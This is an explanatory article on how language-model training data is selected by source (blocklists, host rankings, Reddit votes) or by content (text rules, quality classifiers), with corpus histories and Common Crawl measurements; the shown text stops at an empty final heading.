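# Selecting language model training data by source or by content

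## What it means to select text by its source or by its content

A pretraining corpus is the text from which a large language model first learns. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in the corpus, and a training program adjusts it after each batch of predictions. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions, but most of its knowledge comes from pretraining. A modern corpus holds trillions of tokens, more than books and encyclopaedias can supply, so developers take most of the text from the open web. Useful pages there are mixed with spam, error messages, adverts and duplicates, and developers discard most of what they collect.

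People who build training datasets can select text by its source or by its content. A document's source is whoever or whatever it is attributed to, such as an author, a user account, a website or a published dataset. A source filter keeps, drops or weights a document based only on its source, while a content filter uses only the text. For example, a rule that drops every page from a listed spam site is a source filter, and a rule that drops every page of fewer than fifty words is a content filter.

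*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) splits every selection method into a function that scores each document and a mechanism that turns the score into a decision. Source and content filters differ only in what the score is based on. With either kind, the score can determine whether a document is kept, how likely it is to be sampled, or how many times it is repeated.

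### From the crawl to the corpus

Most developers start from Common Crawl, a foundation that copies part of the web every month and gives the copies away. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, a host being one website address such as en.wikipedia.org. A crawler can fetch only a limited number of pages, so Common Crawl has to choose which ones to fetch. It chooses mainly by harmonic centrality, a score for a host's position in the network of links between hosts, according to *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026). So the pool already favors some sources before anyone examines its text.

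The crawler saves pages as HTML, the code a browser uses to display them. Extraction software then pulls out the main text. Common Crawl also offers plain text, but *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish model, avoided it because it contains leftover menus and boilerplate. Extraction can lose some of a document's provenance, the record of where it came from and who handled it. Resiliparse, a popular extractor, does not reliably recover details such as the publication date, so *CORTEX* (2026) used a second tool to get them.

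*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives counts for each stage of filtering. The developers began with 252.6 billion web documents. They first applied a source filter, a blocklist of spam and adult addresses. They then applied content filters: limits on length, symbols and repetition; a list of spam phrases; and a program that identifies the language. Together these steps left 38.8 billion documents.

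The Olmo figures do not separate the blocklist's share from that of the text rules, but *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does so for another English corpus. After exact copies were removed, the blocklist took out 5.5% of the remaining documents. Text rules then took out about 13%, and a model that scored writing, coherence, completeness and safety removed roughly a third of what was left. Content filters therefore accounted for most of the removals, though how much they remove depends heavily on where developers set the thresholds. With the older, uniform versions of the same text rules, Li and colleagues would have kept 32.6% of documents at the rule stage instead of 87.3%.

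Deduplication comes next in the Olmo pipeline. Removing exact copies cut the web pool to 12.8 billion documents, and removing near-duplicates, such as reposts with a new header, cut it to 9.8 billion. The developers kept the copy with the latest crawl date from each cluster of near-duplicates, so a recent repost can replace the original, and the text then enters the corpus under the reposter's web address.

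The last step is mixing, in which developers set mixture weights, the shares of training text drawn from each group of documents. The Olmo team trained many very small models on randomly varied mixtures, fitted a formula that predicts test results from the weights, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted results. In the final mixture, web pages made up 76.1% of the training tokens, academic PDFs 13.6%, program code 6.9%, and Wikipedia with Wikibooks 0.04%. These weights are by source, but the team also selected by content within the web pages, sorting documents into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers and weighting the resulting 480 groups. Of the initial 252.6 billion web documents, 3.15 billion contributed to training, or about one in eighty.

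*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes weighting documents by tier, with better tiers appearing more often in training. This requires more of a content filter than a simple cut-off does, because the classifier has to rank documents correctly along the whole scale rather than only separate good from bad.

Pipelines therefore select by source when they crawl, apply blocklists and mix datasets, and nearly every step in between selects by content. Ostendorff surveyed the quality signals in production pipelines and found that they use only the text of a page, except for blocklists and collections that start from links shared on social media.

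### What can serve as the source

A source filter accepts or rejects text according to a unit of origin. The finest unit is the author, followed by the account (a Reddit user, say), the code repository, the host, and the whole dataset. A filter can also use the licence, which records what the rights holder permits and is attached to the document much as a name is. Developers may list acceptable units by hand or rank them by a reputation signal, which measures how others regard a source. Examples are links to a site, votes on a post, stars on a repository, and expert ratings of a newspaper.

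For some kinds of text, the author is easy to find. *A Canary in the AI Coal Mine* (2024) recovered author names for biomedical papers, books and a sample of code repositories in one well-known training corpus. In *Lit2Vec* (2026), a chemistry corpus screened by licence, at most 0.3% of records had a missing or malformed author field. Licence details were missing more often, from 10.4% of records, until its makers consulted other databases.

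Crawled web text "lacks consistent and substantive user metadata" (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024, *AboutMe*). Author names are hard to extract even from news articles, which usually carry a byline. In *Author Unknown*, Hatwar, Partridge and colleagues (2024) had readers mark the author names in 754 articles in ten languages, then ran five software packages and one model of their own on the same pages. They scored the output by its character overlap with the correct name, where 1 is a perfect match. The best package averaged 0.48 on English articles and 0.15 on Hindi ones, and no package did well in all the languages. The sample is small and the packages have changed since, but a filter that depended on author names would have bad data for much of the world's news, let alone for anonymous pages.

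The host usually stands in for the author. This is often reasonable, because a company's or a ministry's own site more or less has its host as its author, and Lucy and colleagues classed three quarters of the 10.3 million websites they collected, all with an "about" page, as belonging to organisations. It works poorly where many people write under one address, and how many do depends on which part of the address defines the source. Common Crawl's URL index can group pages by registered domain, the part of an address that someone buys, and *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets* notes that all subdomains are then combined into one entry. Under that grouping, blogspot.com is a single source, although each blog on it has its own host and writer.

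### How a quality classifier learns from a reference corpus

Content filters range from word counts to trained models. A trained filter, called a quality classifier, is a small model that scores each document. Developers most often build one from a reference corpus, which is text they have picked as an example of good writing. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Software turns every document into a list of numbers that represents its wording. The developers then fit a classifier to distinguish between equal numbers of documents from the reference corpus and the raw crawl. They run it over the crawl and keep the top-scoring fraction.

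If the classifier were perfect, its score for a document *x* would be

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where the two *p* terms are the probabilities of meeting that document in the reference corpus and in the crawl. A document twice as likely in the reference corpus as in the crawl scores 2/3. The score depends only on the ratio, so a page can do well by being unlike the ordinary web as much as by being like the reference corpus. Nait Saada and colleagues found the effect in training. As they kept smaller and higher-scoring fractions, their models generally improved on exam-style questions, yet often got worse at predicting the reference corpus itself.

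The same arithmetic explains an odd result in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025). A widely used type of classifier gave many well-formed texts that resembled news articles a 0% chance of being high quality. The classifier was trained with the crawl as its example of bad text, and clean news prose is common in the crawl.

Selection by content also depends on source when a classifier's examples of good text are chosen by where they came from. Albalak and colleagues say that "high-quality" usually means text that people are known to have written and have probably edited, and the examples they list are sources such as Wikipedia, books, patents and peer-reviewed articles. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter for OpenAI's GPT-3 from its published description. Their good examples were 80 million words each from Wikipedia,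 a collection of e-books, and web pages that Reddit users had shared in posts with at least three upvotes. Their bad examples were 240 million words of random crawl. The classifier correctly sorted documents containing 91.7% of the test words, without access to an address or a name. But the choice of publishers and the count of votes had determined which text it rewarded. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a later classifier that learned from machine-written instructions and from high-scoring posts in a single Reddit forum, r/ExplainLikeImFive.

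A filter trained to recognise text from sources such as Wikipedia judges new pages by their wording. It can therefore accept a page from an unknown site that reads like Wikipedia and reject one from a trusted site that does not.

A content filter can be trained without a reference corpus. A large language model rates a sample of pages for a trait such as educational value, and a small classifier learns to reproduce the ratings. The labels then don't depend on a page's source, but they still depend on its style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. Average scores rose under all three classifiers tested, in one case from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale that runs to 5. At a common cut-off, rewriting alone got roughly 5 to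 7% of pages past the filter, depending on the classifier. Some of the rise may be deserved, since rewriting also removes clutter, but the scores may partly reflect style rather than educational value.

### The case for each method

The main argument for source filters is that wording often does not show whether a text is accurate, but publishers that employ reviewers and correct their mistakes tend to have fewer errors. A table of drug doses with one wrong digit, for example, reads exactly like a correct one. Gururangan and colleagues tested whether their rebuilt filter detected accuracy anyway by comparing its scores with factuality ratings of news outlets, and found that the two did not correspond.

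Source filters also need little computation. Looking up an address in a list requires no text extraction and, if the crawler does it, no download. As Ostendorff points out, a crawler that ranks pages by content has to fetch, extract and score every candidate, while a decision about a host covers all its pages. Sometimes the source is also better evidence than the content. Albalak and colleagues report that for languages with little text online, such as Uyghur, choosing known addresses can be more reliable than running a language classifier.

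The argument for content filters is that page quality varies within a host. Even a good site has stale and broken pages, and careful answers from people who know the subject occasionally appear on bad sites. Only a method that scores each page can separate them. Such a method can also select text by writers with no reputation, who are most of the writers on the web, and it can be used when the source label is missing or wrong.

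Developers have also tried to make content filters sensitive to accuracy. The pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) blocks known malicious domains by address, then uses fine-tuned language models to score every document on factual accuracy and other traits. This should catch well-known falsehoods, but it seems less likely to catch a wrong digit, because a scoring model can compare a claim only with the rest of the page and with what it learned in training.

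### An invented example: a hospital site and a forum

Suppose a crawl contains a hospital's site with 90 good pages and 10 bad ones, and a health forum with 30 good pages and 70 bad ones. The developer wants the 120 good pages and can measure a filter's success by its precision, which is the share of the kept pages that are good, and its recall, which is the share of all the good pages that it keeps.

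Suppose a developer is selecting training pages from a hospital's website and a forum. A source filter keeps every page from the hospital's site and drops every page from the forum. A content filter judges each page by its text. In this example, it is a classifier that keeps 80% of the good pages and 20% of the bad pages on each site. The developer can also combine the two filters and keep only pages that pass both, or keep any page that passes at least one.

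| Rule | Good pages kept | Bad pages kept | Precision | Recall | Good forum pages lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 120 | 80 | 60% | 100% | 0 |
| Hospital only | 90 | 10 | 90% | 75% | 30 |
| Classifier only | 96 | 16 | 86% | 80% | 6 |
| Both tests | 72 | 2 | 97% | 60% | 30 |
| Either test | 114 | 24 | 83% | 95% | 6 |

The hospital rule and the classifier have similar precision and recall, but they differ far more in whom they exclude. The hospital rule excludes all 30 good forum pages, along with anything in them that patients know and hospitals do not write down. The classifier excludes 6 of those pages, but it also excludes 18 good hospital pages.

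The trade-off depends on the sizes of the sites. If the forum were ten times larger, with 300 good pages and 700 bad, the hospital rule would still have 90% precision, but its recall would fall to 23% because most of the good pages would be on the forum. The classifier's recall would stay at 80%, but its precision would drop to about 69% because it would wrongly accept 20% of a much larger number of bad pages. A developer would lean towards the classifier if short of text, but might not with text to spare.

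The 97% precision for both tests together assumes that the classifier is as good at spotting bad hospital pages as bad forum pages. That assumption may well fail, because a hospital's bad pages are likely to be outdated advice in polished prose. If the classifier passed 80% of those, as it does the good pages, the combined rule would keep 72 good pages and 8 bad ones. Precision would be 90%, the same as with the hospital rule alone, and recall would fall from 75% to 60%.

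## Corpus documentation: how published datasets have used source and text

Since 2019, developers have gone from choosing web pages mainly by source to choosing them mainly by text. OpenAI built an early corpus from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Developers of the open corpora of 2024 to 2026 first block a small set of unwanted sites, then usually rely on a classifier for most of the selection. Source still affects these corpora through the examples of good text used to train the classifier.

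### From Reddit votes to the GPT-3 classifier

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced GPT-2 and its training set, WebText. Filtering a full web scrape by hand would have cost too much, so they relied on Reddit users' votes. They collected all 45 million outside links from posts with a score of at least three, according to the extracts in service-science.info's *Annotated Bibliography Item*. They took the score as a sign that readers had found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny".

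The vote rule ignores a page's text, so it is a source filter based on reputation. But it applies to single links rather than whole hosts, so a page on an obscure site could get in if a few readers liked it. WebText also had some text rules. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, which documents an open remake, OpenAI took links posted up to December 2017, removed repeated addresses, excluded Wikipedia because it already had a copy, and cleaned the rest with undisclosed heuristics.

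OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, far more than the 19 billion in its expanded WebText, a dataset of pages linked from Reddit. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the company therefore turned to Common Crawl and kept the pages that most resembled its reference corpora, including WebText. Filtering cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

The filter had no fixed cut-off. For each document, OpenAI drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which produces mostly small values and a few large ones, and kept the document if the number exceeded one minus its classifier score *s*. The chance of keeping a document was therefore

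$$P(\text{keep}) = (2 - s)^{-\alpha}$$

where a larger α makes the filter stricter. A document with a perfect score of 1 always survives. OpenAI set α to 9, which gives a document with a score of 0 about one chance in 500, so a few pages unlike the reference corpora still got through.

*The Pile* (2021), an open corpus, reused this rule with a classifier whose only good examples came from OpenWebText2. Its developers reported that the rule kept 59% of documents when α was 1, 24% when it was 3, and 6% when it was 9. They chose 3 because it gave them the amount of text they needed. Developers can thus set the strictness of a quality filter by how much data they want, without separately judging how good a page must be.

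OpenAI used source again when it mixed the data, giving extra weight to the datasets it considered better. The expanded WebText made up about 4% of the available tokens but 22% of the training mix, while the filtered crawl made up 82% of the tokens and 60% of the mix. GPT-3's training run went through WebText 2.9 times but covered less than half of the crawl.

### Word rules in C4 and address rules in RefinedWeb

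Google built C4 for its T5 model by cleaning the April 2019 crawl with text rules alone. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) describes the main rules. Google dropped lines that did not end in punctuation or had fewer than three words, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages that a language detector did not rate as English with 99% confidence. It also dropped any page containing even one word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which is public on GitHub.

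Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, argued that such a rule easily removes medical and legal pages. They also worried that trained classifiers would remove too much writing by minorities. So they filtered adult material by web address alone and used no trained model except to identify the language.

Their address filter had three parts. The largest was a public blocklist of about 4.6 million web addresses. Roughly 99% of these were in its adult category, most of the rest were phishing or malware sites, and only 390 were in a category for hate and racism. The second part scored the words in an address. Some words removed a page wherever they appeared in the address, others only as whole words, and milder ones such as "webcam" only when two of them appeared together.

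Penedo and colleagues checked the blocklist before using it. They ran it on 832 million pages, and 0.73% matched. They then inspected by hand every listed address with more than 4,000 matches, and found blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites among them. Fewer than 100 entries were wrong, but these accounted for a significant part of what the list removed, because each site had thousands of pages. They did not check smaller sites this way, so any listed by mistake probably stayed blocked.

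The third part removed 16 well-known addresses, including those of Wikipedia, arXiv, GitHub, Reddit and Stack Overflow. Penedo and colleagues wanted to test whether ordinary web pages could train a good model without these sites, and they expected other developers to add the sites from separate copies. They did not object to the sites' quality. A site's absence from a web corpus therefore does not show that the corpus developers distrusted it, or even that the final training mix lacks it.

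The URL filter, text extraction and language identification left 48% of the original documents, with language identification removing the most. Rules on repetition, length and stray lines reduced this to 23%, and deduplication left just over 10%.

### Who compiles the blocklists

RefinedWeb's blocklist, known to developers as UT1, comes from the Université Toulouse Capitole in France. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), people and automated programs both contribute entries, and Fabrice Prigent updates the list two or three times a week. Schools use it to control what pupils can open. It is meant to keep users away from certain sites, not to judge whether their text would help a language model. A blocked site may have good prose, and most bad writing on the web is on sites that schools have no reason to block.

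Developers use the UT1 list in different ways. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German model whose developers block categories including advertising, fake news, adult sites and malware. *GlotCC* (2024), a corpus for minority languages, only labels pages with their UT1 category and leaves removal to the user, mainly because the list has false positives.

*Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes using page text to decide which hosts to block. The corpus's developers found that the UT1 blocklist covered too few Japanese sites, so they measured the share of each host's pages that contained flagged expressions or the name of a dating site. If the share passed a threshold, they blocked the entire host, including pages whose own text was fine. They set the thresholds low to catch as much harmful text as possible, and acknowledged that the resulting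 list contains many harmless sites. They also blocked Wikipedia, which they planned to add from a separate copy.

Blocklists remove little of the crawl. For Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Olmo 3 models, developers combined the banned-word lists from RefinedWeb and FineWeb, a later corpus by Hugging Face. *Olmo 3* reports that the address filters removed 2.3 billion documents, or 0.9% of the pool. *FLUX* (2026), a company's report on a new English pipeline, found that the UT1 blocklist removed 0.26% of tokens. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the first is a share of documents and the second a share of tokens.

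The text rules in Dolma 3 removed far more documents than the address filters did. Limits on length removed 103.4 billion, about 45 times as many as the address filters, while limits on symbols removed 56.5 billion and limits on internal repetition 32.1 billion. These counts depend on the order of the steps, because a spam page that is also too short is counted only under whichever filter runs first. The address filters ran first, so their 0.9% may include documents that the other rules would also have removed.

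### Classifiers in current corpora

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) made a classifier the central step in building their corpus, DCLM-Baseline. They started from 240 trillion tokens of crawled text, applied RefinedWeb's rules, removed duplicates, and then kept the top 10% of documents by classifier score. The classifier uses fastText, a program that judges a document by its words and pairs of neighbouring words and needs little enough computation to run on billions of pages. They trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them good examples and half a random sample of filtered web text.

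The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written largely by language models, and from high-scoring posts on Reddit's r/ExplainLikeImFive, where people ask for simple explanations. Li and colleagues compared this choice with older reference corpora by training models with 7 billion parameters and averaging their scores on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. The average was 41.0 with the new examples, 37.5 with a GPT-3-style mixture, 35.7 with Wikipedia, and 34.7 with pages linked from Reddit. Many of the tasks consist of questions, so text that answers questions may help partly because it resembles the tests.

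Reddit votes thus decided what went into both WebText and the DCLM classifier's training set. In WebText, votes admitted individual pages, while in DCLM, votes on one forum helped define a style that the classifier was then used to select from the whole crawl. Pages by authors who had never used Reddit could therefore be selected. The classifier also did better than a filter that ranked pages by PageRank.

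FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, uses a score for educational value instead. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a classifier that rates each page from 0 to 5 for academic subject matter and polish. Developers usually keep pages that score 3 or more. Li and colleagues put FineWeb at 15 trillion tokens and FineWeb-Edu at 1.3 trillion, which is about 9% of FineWeb.

Such strict cuts leave developers short of text, so some keep a page if it passes any one of several classifiers. IBM's GneissWeb combined fastText classifiers in this way. *FLUX* adopted the idea, pairing the DCLM classifier with its own and keeping documents that passed either. In a trial on 100 billion tokens, the pair kept 27%.

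Their second classifier uses an unusual reference corpus, built using the training questions from nine standard benchmarks. They scored about a million web pages by similarity to the closest question and used the top tenth as good examples. They then measured success on the same nine benchmarks. They did not train on the test questions, but the filter favours pages that resemble benchmark questions, so higher scores are weaker evidence of better text in general. On MMLU, one of the nine, their model with 3 billion parameters scored 32.1%, against 32.0% for one trained on DCLM data. MMLU is a multiple-choice test on which guessing would give 25%.

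Nvidia's Nemotron-CC also combines several classifiers. It relaxes the handwritten rules and adds text that language models wrote from web pages. When the Olmo team tested this added text in short training runs, the question-and-answer pairs helped, but the other kinds, such as condensed pages and lists of extracted facts, did worse than natural text. Rewriting also makes source harder to use later, because the facts come from a web host and the wording from a model.

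Dolma 3 uses classifier scores more gradually, discarding the lowest-scoring 40% of each topic and repeating the best pages up to seven times. The developers trained the classifier on the DCLM examples and two collections of chatbot conversations. They tested the method on models with 1 billion parameters, measuring how well each model predicted correct answers. On general questions, repetition gave 1.00 bits per byte, where lower is better, while simply keeping a top slice gave 1.03 to 1.07, depending on the slice's size.

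Source had a larger role in selecting Dolma 3's academic PDFs. The developers started their own crawler at academic sites and paper repositories, and it collected 238 million documents. Text rules, deduplication and a screen for personal information then cut these to 108 million.

| Corpus | Selection by source | Selection by text | Published shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebText (2019) | Links from Reddit posts scoring 3 or more; no Wikipedia | Undisclosed cleaning | – |
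| GPT-3 (2020) | Weights for five datasets | Classifier with a random cut | 45 TB of crawl cut to 570 GB |
| C4 (2019) | None | Punctuation, length, language, word list | – |
| RefinedWeb (2023) | UT1 list, words in addresses, 16 curated sites removed | Language, repetition, length | List matched 0.73% of test pages |
| DCLM-Baseline (2024) | Blocklist | RefinedWeb's rules, fastText classifier | Classifier keeps 10% |
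| FineWeb-Edu (2024) | Blocklist | Text rules, educational score | About 9% of FineWeb's tokens |
| Dolma 3 (2025) | Blocklist, academic crawl, dataset weights | Text rules, topics, quality tiers | Blocklist removes 0.9%, length limits 40% |
| FLUX (2026) | UT1 list | Text rules, two classifiers | List removes 0.26% of tokens |

Many developers now reuse these corpora instead of filtering a crawl themselves. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training mix of about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of it web text, that combines DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu and relies on their existing filters. Its developers did not remove pages that appear in both, so a page that both classifiers rate highly can occur twice. This gives unintended extra weight to writing that is both explanatory and academic. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model trained on 8.2 trillion tokens, with most of its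 English web text taken from version 2.1 of Nemotron-CC. Through such reuse, a blocklist or a choice of classifier training examples from several years ago can affect models whose developers never examined it.

### Opt-outs by named people

Few published rules apply to individual authors. The Stack, a public dataset of program code from the BigCode research project, has one that lets programmers ask BigCode to leave out the repositories under their account, regardless of the code's content. By the first cut-off, BigCode had received nine requests covering 299 repositories. Many programmers may not have known that the dataset existed, so the small number of requests does not show that the others approved.

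The rule is possible because code repositories have an account name attached, which most web pages lack. However, a request that removes one account's code does not remove copies that other programmers may have made in their own repositories.

More often, developers select code by licence. *OPEN-1B* kept only files from the second version of The Stack whose licences permit free reuse. Website owners can similarly refuse crawling through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. The Olmo team's PDF crawler followed these rules, but they are set by whoever runs the site, who may not be the author of its content.

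### Limits of published documentation

The share of text that a rule removes is a poor guide to its effect on a model. In small training runs for *FLUX*, a standard set of text rules, including C4's word list, cut the corpus from 42.4 to 23.4 billion tokens and raised the average test score from 41.8 to 44.2. The final version of the rules dropped the word list and deleted bad lines instead of whole pages. It kept 27.2 billion tokens, and the average score rose to 45.5. Because several rules changed at once, these runs do not isolate the effect of the word list. A blocklist that removes 0.3% of tokens could likewise matter a great deal or hardly at all, and measuring its effect would require training with and without it.

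Paris (2026) points out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that removal figures also omit every page that Common Crawl never fetched, and that no later filter can recover those pages.

Closed laboratories publish much less. Li and colleagues note that even the developers of the open-weight models Llama, Mistral and Gemma have not released their training sets and describe them only in broad terms. OpenAI published how heavily it weighted each dataset in training GPT-3, but that was in 2020. The open corpora are therefore weak evidence about whether the largest companies rank hosts, pay for particular publishers' text or keep private lists of trusted authors.

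## Measurements of the web: how far a site predicts the quality of its pages

A filter that accepts or rejects whole hosts works well only if the pages on each host are similar in quality. Published corpora are poorly suited to checking this because they omit the pages that scored badly. Ostendorff, a researcher at Common Crawl, therefore rescored the pages in the raw crawl.

Ostendorff picked 224 archive files at random, about 0.25% of the total, from the crawl of February and March 2024 and extracted the text of their pages. The main sample kept only hosts with at least three documents, leaving 3.01 million documents on 532,628 hosts. Ten fastText classifiers scored every document. Six of them, including the DCLM classifier and a fast imitation of the FineWeb-Edu classifier, predict how useful a page would be for pretraining. The other four score how much a page deals with science, education,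 technology or medicine. "Quality" here means a classifier's score, which Ostendorff describes as only a proxy.

### How much of the variation lies between hosts

The intraclass correlation measures how alike the pages of one host are:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The between-host variance measures how far hosts' averages differ from one another, and the within-host variance measures how far pages differ from their own host's average. The ICC would be 1 if every page on a host had the same score, and 0 if knowing the host did not help in guessing a page's score. It is also the expected correlation between the scores of two pages picked at random from the same host.

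Across the ten classifiers, Ostendorff found ICC values from 0.43 to 0.62, so about half of the variance in scores lies between hosts. At an ICC of 0.5, the typical spread of scores within a host is √0.5, or 71%, of the spread across the whole crawl. Predicting each page's score from its host's exact average would therefore give errors 71% as large as predicting the overall average for every page.

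The figures give little support to the idea that hosts look consistent only because most sites keep to one subject. In a smaller sample of 104,098 documents, the four topic classifiers had ICCs of 0.47 to 0.58, and the English-trained quality classifiers had ICCs of 0.46 to 0.65. Language is harder to rule out as an explanation. Most sites publish mainly in one language, and some of the classifiers score English and other languages very differently, so part of the variation between hosts is variation between languages. The ICC would probably be lower among English hosts alone.

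### How many pages a sample needs

If pages from one host are moderately alike, a few of them should give a fair idea of the rest. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over *m* pages per host:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{m \cdot \text{ICC}}{1 + (m-1) \cdot \text{ICC}}$$

Reliability here is the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate samples of *m* pages from the same hosts. With an ICC of 0.5, three pages give 1.5/2 = 0.75, and five pages give 2.5/3 = 0.83. The gain from each extra page shrinks quickly, as the formula's results for the lowest ICC, a middling one and the highest show:

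| Pages sampled per host | ICC 0.43 | ICC 0.50 | ICC 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Ostendorff also tested the idea directly by comparing the share of good pages (those scoring above 0.5) in a small sample with the share among the host's remaining pages. The rank correlation was 0.53 for samples of three pages and 0.57 for samples of five, and it levelled off at around 15 to 20 pages. These figures are well below the formula's, probably because the test reduces each score to a pass or a fail, which leaves only four possible results for a three-page sample.

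### Sampling first and crawling deeply afterwards

Ostendorff's sample-then-deepen policy decides how many pages to fetch from each host by first fetching and scoring three pages from every host. The crawler then ranks the hosts by their share of good pages and fetches them in full, starting with the best, until it has used up its budget. The policy cannot pick out the good pages within a host, because the crawler has to fetch a page before scoring it.

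In simulations with small budgets, the policy collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as a crawler that took the same number of pages from every host. The advantage fell to 1.7 times as the budget grew, because crawlers that fetch nearly everything end up with nearly the same pages. The policy also performed nearly as well as an oracle, a hypothetical crawler given each host's true share of good pages in advance.

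Sample-then-deepen is a source filter that uses a content classifier to build its list of hosts. Ostendorff uses this combination to choose hosts, while the Japanese corpus described earlier used it to block them. It shares the main weakness of other host filters, which is that they lose good pages on low-ranked hosts. In the invented example of a hospital site with 90% good pages and a forum with 30%, a sample of three forum pages would contain no good ones about a third of the time (0.7³ = 34%). Even with a perfect estimate, the crawler would rank the forum below the hospital and, on a tight budget, skip the forum's good pages.

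The simulations used pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, so they do not show how the policy would perform on a live crawl, where servers respond slowly and new links keep appearing. They also left out hosts with very few pages in the sample. Ostendorff warns that the policy could reduce the amount of text from languages and regions that a classifier scores poorly. A developer could not undo this later by choosing a fairer classifier.

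### How Common Crawl ranks hosts

Common Crawl allocates its own budget by links. Boldi and Vigna (2013), in *Axioms for Centrality*, define the harmonic centrality of a host *x* as

$$H(x) = \sum_{y \neq x} \frac{1}{d(y,x)}$$

where *d(y, x)* is the smallest number of links that lead from host *y* to host *x*. A host with direct links from 10 others, and with 40 more two links away, scores 10 + 40/2 = 30. A host from which no path leads to *x* adds zero. An older measure, closeness, takes one over the sum of all distances, so a single unconnected host makes the sum infinite and the score zero. PageRank, which Google's founders devised for search, differs in giving a link more weight if it comes from a host that itself ranks highly.

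According to Common Crawl's account of its history, its first crawler used PageRank. In 2017 the foundation began building its own map of links between hosts to rank them, and it reported that spam had less influence on harmonic centrality than on PageRank (Common Crawl, 2017).

Sebastian Nagel, then Common Crawl's crawl engineer, explained in a reply to *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project* (Thrush, 2022) how the ranking affects the crawl. Common Crawl keeps a database of known addresses, and a host's centrality rank determines how many of its addresses the database can hold. Before each crawl, software gives every address a score that starts from that rank. The score rises a little for each day since the last fetch, and more if the crawler has never fetched the page. It falls a little for each day since the crawler last saw a link to the page, and more if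 the page was missing or unchanged at the last fetch. The crawler skips addresses that score below a threshold and fetches the rest in order of score, up to a limit for each host.

Most of the hosts Common Crawl lists have no pages in its November 2026 crawl. *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs September, October, and November 2026* (2026) lists 250.6 million hosts, many of them known only from a link on another site. *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports pages from 41.2 million.

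Sites that appear in one crawl tend to appear in later ones. Paris studied 51 crawls from 2020 to 2025, treating each as a sample from a changing pool of registered domains. The overlap between two crawls levelled off as the time between them grew, whereas it would have shrunk towards zero if every domain had the same chance of disappearing. In the best-fitting model, about 40% of domains form a permanent core that the crawler captures every time. Hosts' ranks are also stable, and Ostendorff found correlations of 0.85 to 0.92 between ranks up to 15 months apart. A developer who combines many monthly crawls therefore gets many of the same sites repeatedly.

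### Centrality as a guide to page scores

Ostendorff tested whether centrality helps a crawler find good pages by simulating a crawl of 10% of the pages in the sample. A crawl that took hosts in order of harmonic centrality found 0.7 to 1.8 times as many good pages as one that took them at random, depending on the classifier. The oracle found 4.0 to 8.0 times as many as the random crawl. PageRank did no better than harmonic centrality, finding 0.73 times as many as the random crawl with the DCLM classifier and 1.47 times as many with FineWeb-Edu. Using centrality to decide how deeply to crawl each host gave nearly the same result as taking the same number of pages from every host.

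At the same budget, crawling in order of centrality also reached hosts under only 223 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .fr), compared with 422 for random order. A crawler that follows centrality therefore loses much geographical variety for little or no gain in classifier scores.

Language distorts these comparisons. Common Crawl's *Web Graph Embeddings* describes a model that learned from links between 52.9 million hosts without seeing any text or addresses. The model still placed English and Chinese sites in separate regions, because sites tend to link to others in their own language. A site's centrality therefore probably depends partly on how many other sites share its language.

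Classifier scores also depend on a page's language. The median DCLM score was 0.29 for non-English hosts and 0.0005 for English ones. The DCLM classifier learned what ordinary text looks like from English web pages, so a page in another language probably scores well because it looks unlike them rather than because it is better. The correlation between centrality and DCLM score was −0.08 over all hosts, but slightly positive among English hosts (0.06) and among non-English hosts (0.02). The overall correlation was negative only because of the difference between the two groups. A quality classifier from Nemotron-CC favours English, and pooling the languages made centrality look more useful for predicting its scores than it was within either group.

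Centrality is still a poor guide to page quality when the languages are separated. The strongest correlation among English hosts was 0.24, for FineWeb-Edu. Measuring each host by only a few pages could explain only a little of this weakness. Ostendorff calculates that with an average of about five pages per host, a perfect signal could still reach a correlation of about 0.9.

### What the crawler leaves behind

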